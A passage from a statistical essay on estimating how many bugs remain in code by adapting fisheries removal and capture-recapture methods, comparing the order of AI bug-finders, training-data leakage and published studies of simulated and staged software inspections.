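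Models that allow catchability to fall are only a partial remedy. van Dishoeck (2009), in *Effects of catchability variation on performance of depletion estimators*, simulated four passes through a population of 100 fish. When catchability started at 0.4 and halved with every pass, estimates from a model designed for declining catchability were 32.5% too low on average, and the model's 95% intervals contained the true total only 52% of the time. When catchability was constant at 0.4, estimates from the models that allowed it to change were 12% to 35% too high. Three or four catches were too few to show how catchability was changing.

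### The same two finders in both orders

The fishing crews used the same equipment on every pass, but two AI systems have different strengths, so the order in which they scan affects both the estimate and the comparison between the systems.

The program from the earlier example has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones. Finder A's detectability is still 0.8 for easy bugs and 0.1 for hard ones. Finder B's is higher for both, at 0.95 and 0.4. Before any bugs are fixed, A finds 40 + 5 = 45 bugs on average and B finds 47.5 + 20 = 67.5, so B's recall is 1.5 times A's.

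If A scans first and the maintainer fixes the 45 bugs it finds, 10 easy and 45 hard bugs remain. B then finds 9.5 easy and 18 hard bugs, or 27.5 in total. If B scans first and the maintainer fixes what it finds, 2.5 easy and 30 hard bugs remain, and A then finds 2 easy and 3 hard bugs, or 5 in total.

| | A scans first | B scans first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs A finds | 45 | 5 |
| Bugs B finds | 27.5 | 67.5 |
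| B's catch divided by A's (true ratio of recalls 1.5) | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Bugs found by both scans together | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Removal estimate (true total 100) | 116 | 73 |
| Estimated bugs remaining (true number 27.5) | 43 | 0.4 |

A maintainer who ran A first could conclude that B is the weaker tool, and one who ran B first could conclude that A is nearly useless. Both would be comparing everything the first finder found with what the second found after those bugs were fixed. The newest AI model usually scans last, so a low count may reflect how many bugs earlier models had already found more than the new model's ability.

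The estimate of 116 is reasonable only because two large errors partly cancel. Unequal detectability lowers the estimate, which would be 62 if a second copy of A followed A. B's greater skill raises it, because B finds more bugs in the second scan than a second copy of A would, and the formula gives a higher estimate when the second catch is larger. If B scans first, both errors lower the estimate, and a maintainer would think the code was clean when 27.5 bugs remained.

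The two finders together catch the same number of bugs on average in either order, because a bug survives only if both miss it, and the chance of that is the product of their chances of missing it. This is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for an easy bug and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a hard one, which leaves an average of 0.5 easy and 27 hard bugs. The order could matter if one bug hides another (say, a crash at startup that stops a finder from testing anything deeper) or if a finder stops after a fixed number of reports.

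The number of bugs caught by the second scan is still useful to the maintainer. If A has already scanned the code, 27.5 is the number of additional bugs that paying for B will uncover. For a series of test-and-fix cycles, *Reliability estimation for a software system with sequential independent reviews* (Rallis, 2001) proposes a different measure of progress, the probability that the cycles have found every fault. In this example, that probability is practically zero.

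### Why two catches cannot settle the matter

Two scans with fixes in between give two counts, but there are three unknowns: the total number of bugs and each finder's recall. Any total at least as large as the number of bugs already found fits the counts exactly for some pair of recalls. The table shows some of the combinations that fit Geer's catches of 78 and 57.

| Assumed total | First finder's recall | Share of the remaining bugs that the second finder found |
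|---|---|---|
| 135 | 58% | 100% |
| 200 | 39% | 47% |
| 290 | 27% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 6% |

The two shares are equal in the row for 290, the removal estimate, so using that estimate to compare the finders assumes they are equally good. If the true total is below 290, the second finder found a larger share of the bugs present when it ran, and if the total is above 290, the first did.

Small differences between the two finders' detection rates can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a program has 100 equally detectable bugs and the first finder catches 30. If the second finder catches 30% of the remaining 70, or 21 bugs, the estimate is correct. If it catches 20% of them, the estimate drops to 56, and if it catches 40%, the estimate rises to 450. At about 43%, both finders catch the same number of bugs and the formula divides by zero. At 50%, the second finder catches 35 bugs and the estimate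 is 30² / (30 − 35), or −180.

A negative total means that the data contradict the assumption of equal recall, under which the second catch should be smaller than the first. That result is obviously wrong, but the estimate of 450 comes from the same kind of error and looks plausible. A second catch larger than the first is likely to be common when a much stronger model follows a weaker one.

More scans do not remove the problem if each one has its own recall. As van Dishoeck notes, there are then k + 1 unknowns, the k recalls and the total, but only k catches. More scans can help if several have the same recall. R Documentation's *Population estimates for k-, 3-, or 2-pass removal data*, which describes a standard fisheries program, includes a test of whether the first catch had a different catchability from the later ones. With catches of 45, 11, 18 and 8 fish, it detects a difference. A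 project could do the same by running one AI system once and then a second one several times, fixing the bugs after each run, though a difference might then arise because the easy bugs were already fixed rather than because the system changed.

Geer suggests treating a product's whole patch history as a removal process. A steady rate of patches may mean that flaws are so dense that removing them makes no noticeable difference, but a small population of flaws can produce the same rate if finders improve. For example, a program with 100 bugs yields 20 in each of five scans if successive finders catch 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100% of the bugs that remain. The number found per scan doesn't fall until no bugs are left. Because AI finders improve every few months, we would put little weight on a steady flow of patches as evidence that flaws are dense.

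The Shape of Code's *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (2018) argues more generally that knowing the date each fault was first discovered is not enough to distinguish between competing models in which faults have different discovery rates. Since those models can imply different numbers of remaining faults, the post dismisses most published estimates as nonsense.

The missing information has to come from another source, and Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) used planted faults. They assumed that the ratio between the rates at which testing finds real and planted faults was known, then examined how sensitive the estimate was to that assumption.

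### Using the short time that bugs stay open

Reports on a live product can still overlap despite the repairs, because a second finder may report a bug before maintainers fix it. Microsoft's tutorial bases a correction on these duplicates. It models internal engineers and outside researchers searching the same product, each finding a constant share of its bugs per month, while maintainers fix a constant share of the open ones.

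The full solution of the tutorial's equations is unwieldy, and fitting it to real bug counts gives "miserable nonsense in practice". Two simpler cases cover most situations. If there are enough open bugs whose reports are recent compared with the usual time to a fix, fixes have had little effect and the ordinary two-list formula works on those bugs alone. If most of the bugs are closed, the maintainer can use counts of fixed bugs and allow for the short time each one was open.

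Suppose that over a year maintainers fix 40 bugs that only the engineers found, 20 that only the outsiders found and 4 that both found. Each bug is fixed a month after it is first found, on average. The two-list formula gives 44 × 24 / 4 = 264 bugs in total. But each party had only about a month to find a bug that the other had already found, so even four duplicates imply fast searching. Solving the equations approximately gives monthly discovery rates of 10% for the engineers and 5% for the outsiders. At those rates, the engineers should find about 2 of the outsiders' 20 bugs while they are open, and the outsiders about 2 of the engineers' 40, which accounts for the 4 duplicates. Over twelve months the two parties would find about 83% of the bugs, so the original total was about 64 / 0.83, or 77.

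If bugs had stayed open for three months instead, the same counts would give an estimate of about 142. The estimate therefore depends as much on the time to a fix as on the bug counts, and a project that fixes some bugs in a day and others in a year has no single fix time to put into the equations.

According to Microsoft's tutorial, the estimate can be off by roughly a factor of two in either direction, and the method needs at least ten bugs from each party and three or four duplicates. The tutorial also warns that the method will work poorly for online services that update continuously, because their bugs are closed too quickly for duplicates to arise. The same problem applies to a project that fixes AI-reported bugs within days.

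### Designs that compare finders fairly

The simplest fair way to compare finders is to run them all on the same frozen snapshot of the code, holding back fixes or applying them only to a separate copy until every scan is finished. In the example, the ratio of confirmed finds is then the correct 1.5, whatever the total. Reviewers should confirm both finders' reports by the same standard, ideally without knowing which finder produced which report.

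A maintainer can use McNemar's test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. The test excludes bugs that both finders found, since these count equally for each. If the finders have equal recall, a bug that only one of them found is as likely to be A's as B's. A single trial of the example might produce 5 bugs that only A found and 28 that only B found. If recall were equal, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000.

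Pairing the lists matters most when they overlap heavily. If one finder reports 45 bugs and another 55, with 40 in common, then 5 are unique to the first and 15 to the second. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Someone who treated 45 and 55 as unrelated counts would expect a difference that large about a third of the time and would probably dismiss it. The test treats each bug as independent, so ten near-copies of one mistake would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The result also covers only one scan of one program by each finder, and an AI system may produce a different list on a second run.

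Sequential scans cannot provide these numbers. When A goes first, the maintainer learns that B found 27.5 bugs that A missed, but not how many of A's 45 bugs B would have missed.

**Random order across many projects.** Some projects will not leave known vulnerabilities open while a second finder works. If there are many such projects, evaluators can toss a coin to decide which finder scans each one first, then compare only the first scans. For projects like the one in the example, A's first scans average 45 bugs and B's 67.5, so the ratio is again 1.5. Counting the second scans too would inflate the ratio to 1.9, with B averaging 47.5 bugs and A 25, because the weaker finder loses a larger share of its finds by going second. The design needs many projects because only one finder can scan each project first, and some projects have far more bugs than others.

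**Fixed bugs as marks.** Fisheries crews that mark fish and put them back can calculate either a removal estimate or a mark-recapture estimate. In an example from Lockwood and Schneider, a crew marks 100 fish on the first pass and catches 80 on the second, 10 of them marked. Ignoring the marked fish leaves catches of 100 and 70, which give a removal estimate of 333. Using the marks gives 744. Lockwood and Schneider attribute the gap to unequal chances of capture, which a crew that had removed the first 100 fish could not have detected from two catches.

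Version control keeps the old code, so a maintainer can fix A's 45 bugs immediately and still run B on the version from before the fixes. The comparison is sound because both finders scan the same code. B should find about 67.5 bugs, 40 of which are also on A's list. The two-list estimate from these counts is 45 × 67.5 / 40, or about 76, which is still too low because the same bugs are easy for both finders. The only extra work is running B on the old code.

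Microsoft's tutorial points out that releasing version 1.0 of a product creates a nearly frozen snapshot, which outsiders test while the engineers work on version 2.0. The outsiders' and engineers' lists of bugs are roughly comparable if the engineers' list includes only bugs in code that both versions share.

Testers can also leave the marks in the running program. *Estimating Residual Fault Hitting Rates by Recapture Sampling* (Lee and Gupta, 1988) studies recapture debugging, in which a programmer repairs a fault but leaves a counter in its place. The counter goes up whenever later testing would have hit the fault again, so testers can count recaptures after the repair. Lee and Gupta knew of no published data that used such counters. The method suits testing that runs the program, but a counter cannot record whether an AI system that only reads the source code would have noticed the fault.

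### What a later finder may already know

A frozen snapshot gives every finder the same code, but newer models may have been trained on information about its bugs. Once a project publishes a fix, the change, the security advisory and often a test that triggers the bug are public, and developers may include them in the next model's training data. That model may then recognise the bugs in the old code instead of finding them, so a rerun on an old version would overstate its ability to find bugs.

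In an extreme case, B scans the example program first and the project publishes fixes for all 67.5 bugs it finds. A later model has only A's ability but has memorised every fix. On the old version, it reports those 67.5 bugs and the 5 that A would have added, 72.5 in total. It appears slightly better than B, although its real recall is a third lower. The two-list estimate is 67.5 × 72.5 / 67.5, or 72.5, which implies that no bugs remain to be found, although 27.5 do.

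A finder can also learn about earlier work during the scan, from the project's issue tracker, its later commits or a web search. The effect depends on how the finder uses the information. Microsoft's tutorial mentions engineers who look where attackers are concentrating, which increases the overlap, and people who search for known bugs before filing their own, which reduces it. An AI system told to skip known issues would also reduce the overlap, so the two-list estimate would be too high.

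Ecologists use model Mb for a similar problem, animals that learn from being trapped. The model gives every animal one probability of capture before its first capture and a different one afterwards. It fits published bugs well enough, because publication changes the chance that later finders will report a bug, even though the bug itself stays the same.

The capture-recapture model estimates the total from first captures only. It uses recaptures to estimate how strongly animals react to being caught, not how many have never been caught. The estimate of the total therefore treats marked animals as if they had been removed from the population, and with two scans it reduces to the removal estimate. Discarding a later AI model's rediscoveries because it might have memorised them thus brings back the assumption of equal recall, along with the unfair comparison between everything one finder found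 and only what the other found among the remaining bugs.

It is safer to keep the reports and fixes private until every finder has scanned the snapshot without access to the web or the project's later history. This is impossible for models that do not exist yet, because users need the fixes long before the next model arrives. A comparison that includes such models can use bugs whose details became public only after the newest model's training data ends. If the newest model's advantage over the older finder is much larger on bugs published before that date than on similar bugs published after it, a likely explanation is that the model remembers the earlier bugs from its training data.

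## Simulated inspections and inspections with known defects

To score an estimate of hidden bugs, researchers need to know how many bugs there were. They have done this in two ways. In a simulation, a computer generates a document with a set number of defects, gives each inspector a probability of finding each one, and uses those probabilities to produce the inspectors' lists at random. In a staged inspection, people separately read a document whose defects the experimenters already know, and each person lists the defects they find.

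Both kinds of study usually report the relative error, which is the estimated number of defects minus the true number, divided by the true number. An estimate of 24 for a document with 30 defects has a relative error of −20%. Simulations can be repeated thousands of times, but they include only the differences between defects and between inspectors that the programmer put in. Staged inspections use real inspectors, but only a small number of inspectors and documents.

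### Simulated inspections

Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, simulated design reviews in which the ecologists' assumptions fail. Each review had five reviewers and 100 faults. Some faults were easier to find than others, and some reviewers were more skilled. They compared the maximum likelihood estimator for Mt, which assumes equally detectable faults, with the jackknife for Mh, which does not. The Mt estimates were generally too low, but the jackknife estimates tended to be far too high, so the Mt estimator performed better overall. Sorting the faults into groups of similar difficulty first improved its estimates further.

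The jackknife did worse even though it was built for faults that differ in how easy they are to find. It adds a fixed share of the faults found only once, whether or not the faults differ. If five reviewers each find 30% of 100 equally detectable faults, the first-order version gives about 112 on average and the second-order version about 120. This excess cancels out only if some faults in the document are hard to find.

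El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections with only two inspectors, the case closest to a pair of AI finders. Every document had 30 defects, of which none, 10, 20 or all were hard. Hard and easy defects had scores of either 0.1 and 0.9 (an extreme gap in difficulty) or 0.4 and 0.6 (a moderate gap). The six pairs of inspectors had ability scores from 0.1 to 0.9, and a defect's detectability was its score multiplied by the inspector's ability. The researchers ran 1,000 inspections in each of the 48 resulting settings and applied six estimators. The table shows the median relative error in six of the settings.

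| Simulated pair | M0 | Two-list formula (Mt) | Chapman's correction (Mt) | Jackknife (Mh) | Chao (Mh) | Sample coverage (Mth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds 72% of the defects, all equally easy | −3% | −3% | 0% | +7% | +7% | −36% |
| Same inspectors, a third of the defects hard | −27% | −30% | −27% | −23% | −20% | −51% |
| Same inspectors, two thirds of the defects hard | −57% | −57% | −53% | −53% | −43% | −66% |
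| One finds 81%, the other 9%, all equally easy | +143% | −13% | −10% | +17% | +343% | +520% |
| Each finds 30%, all equally detectable | −10% | −10% | −13% | −33% | +47% | −16% |
| Each finds 5%, all equally hard | −87% | −87% | −85% | −90% | −73% | −83% |

The first three rows show the effect of unequal detectability. The two inspectors are excellent at finding easy defects but find only 8% of the hard ones, and the estimates fall as hard defects become more common. A longer document would not help, because even with an unlimited number of defects and the same one-third share of hard ones, the two-list estimate would still be 26% too low.

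The fourth row shows why Mt suits two finders of very different skill. M0 and Chao's estimator, which assume equally skilled inspectors, give totals several times too high. The two-list formula and Chapman's version of it stay within about 13% of the true total.

In the last two rows the defects are all alike, so the formula's assumptions hold, but the lists are too short. When each inspector finds 5% of 30 defects, their lists hold one or two defects each and usually have none in common. The two-list formula therefore divided by zero in 924 of the 1,000 runs. Chapman's correction always gives an estimate, but the median was 4.5 defects. Even when each inspector finds 30%, the expected overlap is only 2.7 defects, and the middle half of Chapman's estimates spanned 13 defects.

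Some of Chao's overestimates have a simpler cause, which is the omission of the factor (t − 1)/t from the bound. The simulation's results match this short form. With two lists (t = 2), the factor is one half, so omitting it doubles the estimated number of missed defects. When two inspectors each found 45% of equally detectable defects, the simulation's median error was +32%, and the full form would have been about right.

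El-Emam and Laitenberger recommended Chapman's correction because it always produces an estimate and works when inspectors differ in ability. Its median error was within 20% in 16 of the 48 settings, about −32% in a typical setting, and never above zero. The study's design partly explains why the median error was never positive. Detectability is always the inspector's ability times the defect's difficulty, so both inspectors find the same defects easy. No setting has two inspectors with opposite strengths, which is the case in which the formula overestimates.

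### Whether the estimate leads to the right decision

A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose an organisation wants its inspections to find at least 57% of the defects and orders a second inspection whenever the estimated share is lower. If a pair has found 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, the estimated share is 83% instead of the true 67%. Both shares are above 57%, so the organisation is right not to order a second inspection.

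El-Emam and Laitenberger therefore counted how often the estimates led to the right choice. They used two thresholds from a review of published inspections, 57% (the average share of defects that code inspections find) and 70%. They scored only Chapman's correction and the jackknife, because the other four estimators failed too often to use.

| Share of right decisions in the middle of the 48 settings | 57% threshold | 70% threshold |
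|---|---|---|
| Chapman's correction | 45% | 58% |
| Jackknife | 5% | 2% |
| Never reinspect | 5% | Under 1% |
| Always reinspect | 95% | Over 99% |

With two inspectors, the jackknife adds half of the defects that only one of them found, so its estimate of the total is at most 1.5 times the number found. The estimated share found is therefore always at least two thirds, and at the 57% threshold the jackknife passes every document, regardless of what the inspectors find or miss.

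El-Emam and Laitenberger compared using Chapman's correction to decide whether to reinspect with never reinspecting, which they took to be normal practice. They found that using the correction was usually better. Always reinspecting would have done better still in most settings, because most of the simulated pairs missed many defects, but it would also have been expensive, and real projects may not resemble these 48 settings. At the 57% threshold, Chapman's correction led to the right decision more than 70% of the time in only eight settings, and in all eight the pair had usually found enough defects already. Where a second inspection was usually needed, the correction led to the right decision at most 62% of the time.

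They explained that it worked even that well because the estimates, though too low on average, vary widely, and the high ones trigger the reinspections. They called it cumbersome to rely on bias and imprecision in this way.

### Staged inspections

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tested the method on ordinary text by planting 38 spelling and grammar mistakes and asking inspectors to find them. The maximum likelihood estimate under Mt was too low, as expected from the simulations if some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

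They then tried splitting the mistakes into two groups and adding the groups' estimates. One version separated the mistakes that more than 40% of the inspectors had found from the rest. Its estimates were closer but still too low. The other separated the mistakes that exactly one inspector had found from the rest, and its estimates were too high. This is expected, because no two inspectors found the same mistake in that group, so nothing in its data limits the total.

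Most of the other staged results come from one pair of experiments that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals read requirements documents written in plain English. Two documents, written for teaching, described a cash machine (17 pages, 29 defects) and a parking garage (16 pages, 27 defects). The other two described satellite ground software and had 27 pages and 15 to 18 defects each. The defects were real mistakes from the documents' own history that the experimenters had put back.

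*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used the sessions in which people read in their own way. Six to eight people had read each document alone. To study smaller teams, the researchers combined the individual lists in every possible way, so six readers made 15 pairs or 20 trios. They treated the revised 1995 documents as new ones, which gave eight documents and 139 pairs. They concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

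Their longer paper of 2001 gives more of the figures. Briand and colleagues report these median errors for small teams:

| Inspectors | M0 | Mt, maximum likelihood | Mh, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −36% | −45% | −52% |
| 3 | −28% | −34% | −28% |

The two-list formula gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs. The Mh estimators' median errors fell to between 5% and 16% when there were four or more inspectors.

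Chao's estimators for Mh and Mth often had the smallest median errors, but they were occasionally far off. With three inspectors, one estimate was 15 times the true number. Chao's Mh estimator also failed in about 4% of cases with four or more inspectors, while the jackknife never did. The 2001 paper therefore recommended the jackknife under Mh when at least four experienced inspectors take part. Also allowing for differences in inspectors' skill brought little further benefit, but the inspectors were all professionals from one mature organisation, and the paper cautioned that a mix of experts and beginners might give a different result.

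The number of defects affected accuracy less than the number of inspectors did. The researchers drew random subsets of 6 to 24 defects and recalculated the estimates. Errors fell as the number of defects rose from 6 to 12, mainly for Chao's estimators, and changed little after that.

Both papers analyse the same readings, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The 139 pairs came from only 51 readings, and the same person's list appears in many pairs. The threshold of four inspectors was found for these documents and these readers, and it could easily have been three or six with another set of documents.

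*Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* reached a different recommendation. It compared estimators on inspections with varying numbers and types of inspectors, and found that sample coverage estimators suited inspections best and needed the fewest people to be accurate. In the NASA data, the sample coverage estimator could not be used for pairs of inspectors because its formula divides by the number of inspectors minus two. For larger teams its median error was small, but Briand and colleagues rejected it because it occasionally produced huge overestimates. The disagreement may partly be about how much a rare, very bad estimate should count.

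### Errors in the total and errors in what remains

A relative error of −20% in the estimated total can mean a much larger relative error in the estimated number of defects remaining. If a team has found 24 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, that total is 20% too low, but the estimated number remaining is zero instead of six.

Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists the results of 16 inspections by six to eight people, in enough detail to check how often this happens. The inspections come from the same NASA experiments but include the sessions in which the readers followed a set technique. The maximum likelihood estimator for Mt had an average absolute error of 24% in the total number of defects. Across all 16 inspections, the inspectors missed 99 defects, while the estimates implied that they had missed 15.

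In seven of the 16 inspections, the estimated total equaled the number of defects found, which implied that none remained. This was true for two of the seven documents. In the worst case, the team had found 6 of 18 defects and the estimate was 6, so a manager who trusted it would have passed a document with 12 undetected defects.

Padberg also noticed that four estimates on the NASA documents were good only because the inspectors had found almost every defect, and he called these estimates coincidental. The same effect makes any estimator look better as the team grows, because more inspectors leave fewer undiscovered defects to estimate. Part of the improvement from two inspectors to four or more must come from this. A maintainer who cares about the bugs still in the code needs to know the error in the estimate of how many remain, but these studies seldom report it.

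Most of these studies also do not report how uncertain each estimate is. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) argued in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that intervals are more informative than single figures, and examined them on two newer inspection experiments.

### Correcting estimates with past experience

If an estimator always gave half the true number of defects, doubling its estimates would correct them. Briand and colleagues tested this kind of correction in their 2001 paper. They scaled the estimate for each document to cancel the estimator's median error on the other documents.

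Scaling an estimate also magnifies its noise. Doubling it quadruples its variance, so the estimators that need the largest corrections gain the most noise. For pairs of inspectors, correcting the jackknife brought its median error much closer to zero but made its variance 3.7 times larger. With three inspectors, the results looked good when the researchers pooled all the documents, but much worse when they looked at one document at a time. After correction, estimates that had been very low were still too low, and those that had been nearly correct were too high. The researchers concluded that this kind of correction does not work.

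According to the same paper, Runeson and Wohlin had more success in 1998 with a different use of experience, setting the parameters of their grouping method from earlier inspections. They tested the method on C programs with 16 to 35 defects, and the corrected estimates were significantly better than the plain maximum likelihood estimates under Mt.

Their plain estimates were consistently too high, whereas those for the text and the NASA documents were too low. Runeson and Wohlin attributed this to the inspectors having already found nearly all the defects. A project that had learned from the NASA documents to raise its estimates would have made these estimates worse. Experience can only correct an estimate if the new inspection resembles the old ones, including in the share of defects the inspectors find, and that share is part of what the estimate is supposed to show.

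### Fitting a curve to the finds

Wohlin and Runeson also proposed the detection profile method, which drops the probability model altogether. Briand and colleagues describe it in their 1998 paper:

1. Count how many inspectors found each defect.
2. Sort the defects from the most often found to the least, and plot the counts as a falling row of points.
3. Fit the curve A × e^(−bx) through the points, where x is a defect's place in the row.
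4. Extend the curve to the right. The estimated total is the last place where its height is at least 0.5.

In their example, the fitted curve is 5.155 × e^(−0.087x). Its height is 0.54 at the 26th defect and 0.49 at the 27th, so the estimate is 26 defects. The method is easy to explain with a picture, which Briand and colleagues considered an advantage in practice.

There is no reason to expect the curve to fit the defects that nobody found. In one NASA inspection, five inspectors found 13 of 15 defects, and each of the 13 was found by more than one inspector. Under capture-recapture, that pattern suggests few defects remain. But the curve was still high at the 13th defect and fell slowly to 0.5, so it gave an estimate of about 28 defects.

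Briand and colleagues improved the method by fitting a straight line unless the counts followed the expected order, with the most defects found by only one inspector, the next most by two, and so on. The improved version was still no better overall than the best capture-recapture estimators. For pairs of inspectors, its median error was zero, but it failed 27% of the time, and its worst estimate was more than three times the true number of defects.

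They then wrote a rule that uses the fitted curve if the curve explains at least 80% of the variation in the points and the fit is statistically significant at the 1% level, and otherwise uses the jackknife. On the four inspections of NASA documents, the rule avoided the extreme errors of both methods and had a similar median error. With two or three inspectors, it did about as badly as the jackknife alone. They chose the rule after looking at the same inspections they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new documents.

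### Learning from earlier inspections

*A Novel Empirical Approach to the Defect Content Estimation Problem* (Padberg, 2003) gave two reasons why capture-recapture fails for inspections. A handful of inspectors provides too few trials for the estimates to become stable, and the method ignores what was learned from earlier inspections. Padberg instead treated the problem as prediction, using a program that learns from past inspections, whose true defect totals later became known, how the total relates to features such as the number of defects found.

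Padberg's first version looked for defect totals that would make a new inspection resemble common past ones. It compared inspections by the share of defects the team found and the spread between the team's best and worst members. For an inspection that found 23 of 30 defects, it estimated a total of either 29 or between 33 and 38. With the lowest value in each range as the estimate, the average error on the eight inspections of teaching documents was 6.6%. The method had low confidence on the other eight inspections, and Padberg discarded those estimates.

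Later versions used ordinary linear regression and small neural networks. *Using machine learning for estimating the defect content after an inspection* (Padberg, Ragg and Schoknecht, 2004) reported that the networks clearly outperformed both regression and capture-recapture on the NASA data. The first four rows of the table come from Padberg's 2003 summary. The last row is a simple comparison using the same 16 true totals.

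| Method | Average error, ignoring sign | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture (Mt) | 24% | −67% |
| Detection profile | 36% | +113% |
| Linear regression | 11% | 40% |
| Neural network | 6% | −17% |
| Average total in the other inspections of the same kind of document | 6% | −14% |

The method in the last row uses no defect data from the inspection being estimated. It predicts the average true total of the other seven inspections of the same kind of document, teaching or NASA. It matches the neural network because the 16 inspections covered only four documents, whose true totals were 15, 18, 28 or 30. Padberg tested the network on each inspection after leaving that inspection out of the training data, but other inspections with the same true total stayed in. A network could therefore do well by using the number of defects found to classify the document as teaching or NASA.

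Learning from past inspections may still help an organisation with a long record of similar documents. The NASA benchmark can't show that it does, because a test would need documents that were not in the training data in any form. An estimator trained on repeated AI scans of a few programs and tested on further scans of those programs would have the same problem.

### Asking the inspectors

The alternative to capture-recapture that takes the least effort needs only one inspector and no overlap between inspectors' findings. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom to estimate what percentage of a module's defects they had found. Each had just used a checklist to inspect one of three C modules, which were 375 to 666 lines long. If an engineer found 6 defects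 and guessed 60%, the estimated total would be 10.

The modules had 8 to 11 known defects. A colleague who knew the code had planted most of them, and the researchers added any real ones that the engineers found. The engineers' guesses had a median relative error of zero, which means only that the high and low guesses balanced. A quarter of the guesses were at least 25% too low, another quarter were at least 21% too high, and one was an extreme overestimate. Chao's Mh estimator also had a median relative error of zero for pairs of inspectors on the satellite documents, but its estimates were more widely scattered than the engineers' guesses.

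The engineers' experience with C or with the product had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Using their guesses to decide whether to reinspect gave better results than never reinspecting when the quality threshold was strict, and similar results when it was lax. El Emam and colleagues also cite a 1985 study by Selby, in which people who read code judged their own success rather well, with a correlation of 0.79 between the estimated and actual shares of faults they found.

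The engineers may have succeeded because they knew roughly how many defects to expect in a module of that size. If so, they were using something like the method in the last row of the table above, and their guesses would be less useful for code with an unusual number of defects. The study cannot show whether this explains their success, because it covered only three modules, all with similar total numbers of defects.

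### What carries over to AI finders

The results that depend only on arithmetic also apply to AI finders. If the same bugs are easy for two AI systems to find, the two-list formula will underestimate the number of bugs, and the jackknife cannot correct this with only two lists. Longer bug lists reduce the noise but not this error.

The sizes of the errors in the staged inspections do not carry over to AI systems searching large programs. No document in those inspections had more than 38 defects, and each was short enough for one person to read from start to finish. An AI system searching a large program may never open the file that contains a bug, and its recall may be well below the 57% average for human inspections. If two systems each find 5% of 300 equally detectable bugs, each reports about 15 and they typically share one. Chapman's correction then gives an estimate of about 127 bugs,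 less than half the true number, even though every assumption holds.

The advice to use at least four inspectors is easier to follow with AI, because another run costs far less than another engineer's time. But the NASA teams consisted of different people, whereas four runs of one model tend to miss the same defects. The runs may therefore provide the extra overlap that the estimators need, but not the variety that made the human lists informative. Four different models would be more like a human team, but these experiments don't show how much more.

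The experimenters also had a list of the actual defects, so they could discard false alarms. In the NASA experiments, two people merged different descriptions of the same defect. A maintainer with several AI reports has to do both without such a list, and the resulting mistakes add to the errors reported here.

The NASA studies' method of reusing data is worth copying. An evaluator with eight AI systems' bug lists for a program with known bugs can form all 28 pairs and 70 groups of four, apply each estimator, and compare the estimated number of missed bugs with the true number. Repeating this on many programs would show how the errors vary with the models and the code. Many groups drawn from a single program would mostly reuse the same few lists, as they did in the NASA studies.

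## Inspections and tests of real project work

Researchers don't know all of a real project's defects in advance, so they can only compare an estimate with the defects found later, through another inspection, testing or failures after release. All of these leave some defects undiscovered, so the total used for comparison is usually too low, which makes the estimate look higher than it should. Suppose a design has 100 defects, a team estimates 85, and all the later work brings the number of known defects to 80. The estimate is 15% too low, but it appears 6% too high when compared with the 80 known defects.

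The comparison also comes late. Hanna Scott's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Fault and Failure Prediction and Estimation*, points out that counting the failures a program can produce means running it for a long time after release, when the number can no longer help the project. Scott therefore developed estimates that a team can repeat and track as new information comes in.

### The first design reviews and the decade after them

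Stephen Eick, Clive Loader and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs brought capture-recapture into software engineering in 1992, with *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*. They applied it to requirements and design documents, where a fault takes less work to fix than it does once programmers have built on it. Reviewers read each document separately before they met, so the team could record who had found each fault and use the overlap to estimate how many faults everyone had missed. A high estimate was a reason to review the document again before coding began.

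A fault that someone first notices at the meeting does not fit into such a record, because no reviewer found it alone. The team can still subtract it from the estimate of missed faults. If the overlap suggests that the reviewers missed 12 faults and the team finds 4 of them at the meeting, about 8 remain.

Briand and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, credit Eick's group with another check that doesn't use data on who found which defect. A team reinspects a document if the number of defects found differs significantly from the historical average, because too many defects suggest a poor document and too few suggest a poor inspection. Briand and colleagues object that this check may send back a good document and pass a bad one that the team inspected badly, so it works only if documents have roughly the same density of defects.

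The overlap between reviewers' findings can distinguish a document with few defects from one where the reviewers missed many. Suppose the historical average is 20 defects. One document has only 8, and two reviewers find 7 each, with 6 in common. Another has 50, and two reviewers find 11 each, with 2 in common, so together they find 20. A check against the historical average flags the first document and passes the second. The two-list formula estimates about 8 defects in the first and about 60 in the second. The second estimate is too high, but it still leads to the right decision, which is to inspect that document again.

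For the next ten years, researchers mostly evaluated the method instead of using it. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) sorts the papers published since 1992 into theory, evaluation and application. Biostatisticians had already worked out most of the theory. Most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator for Mh, the model that assumes some defects are easier to find than others but all inspectors are equally likely to find a given defect. The review concluded that the field needed experience of applying the method, and it proposed an inspection process with decision points based on the estimates.

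Liu, Rong and colleagues published a systematic review in 2015. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found that the jackknife, Chao's estimator for Mh and Chao's estimator for Mt were the most studied and most effective estimators in software engineering. That ranking was based largely on inspections, and two of the three estimators performed badly when Wang's group used them to decide when to end live testing.

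In a 2002 case study, Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues estimated how many components would have defects after release even though testing had found none in them. They compared capture-recapture and curve fitting with a simple method based on experience, and judged that the methods worked "quite well". They noted that the methods need no historical data, so a team can apply them to a new system or to a release very different from the last one.

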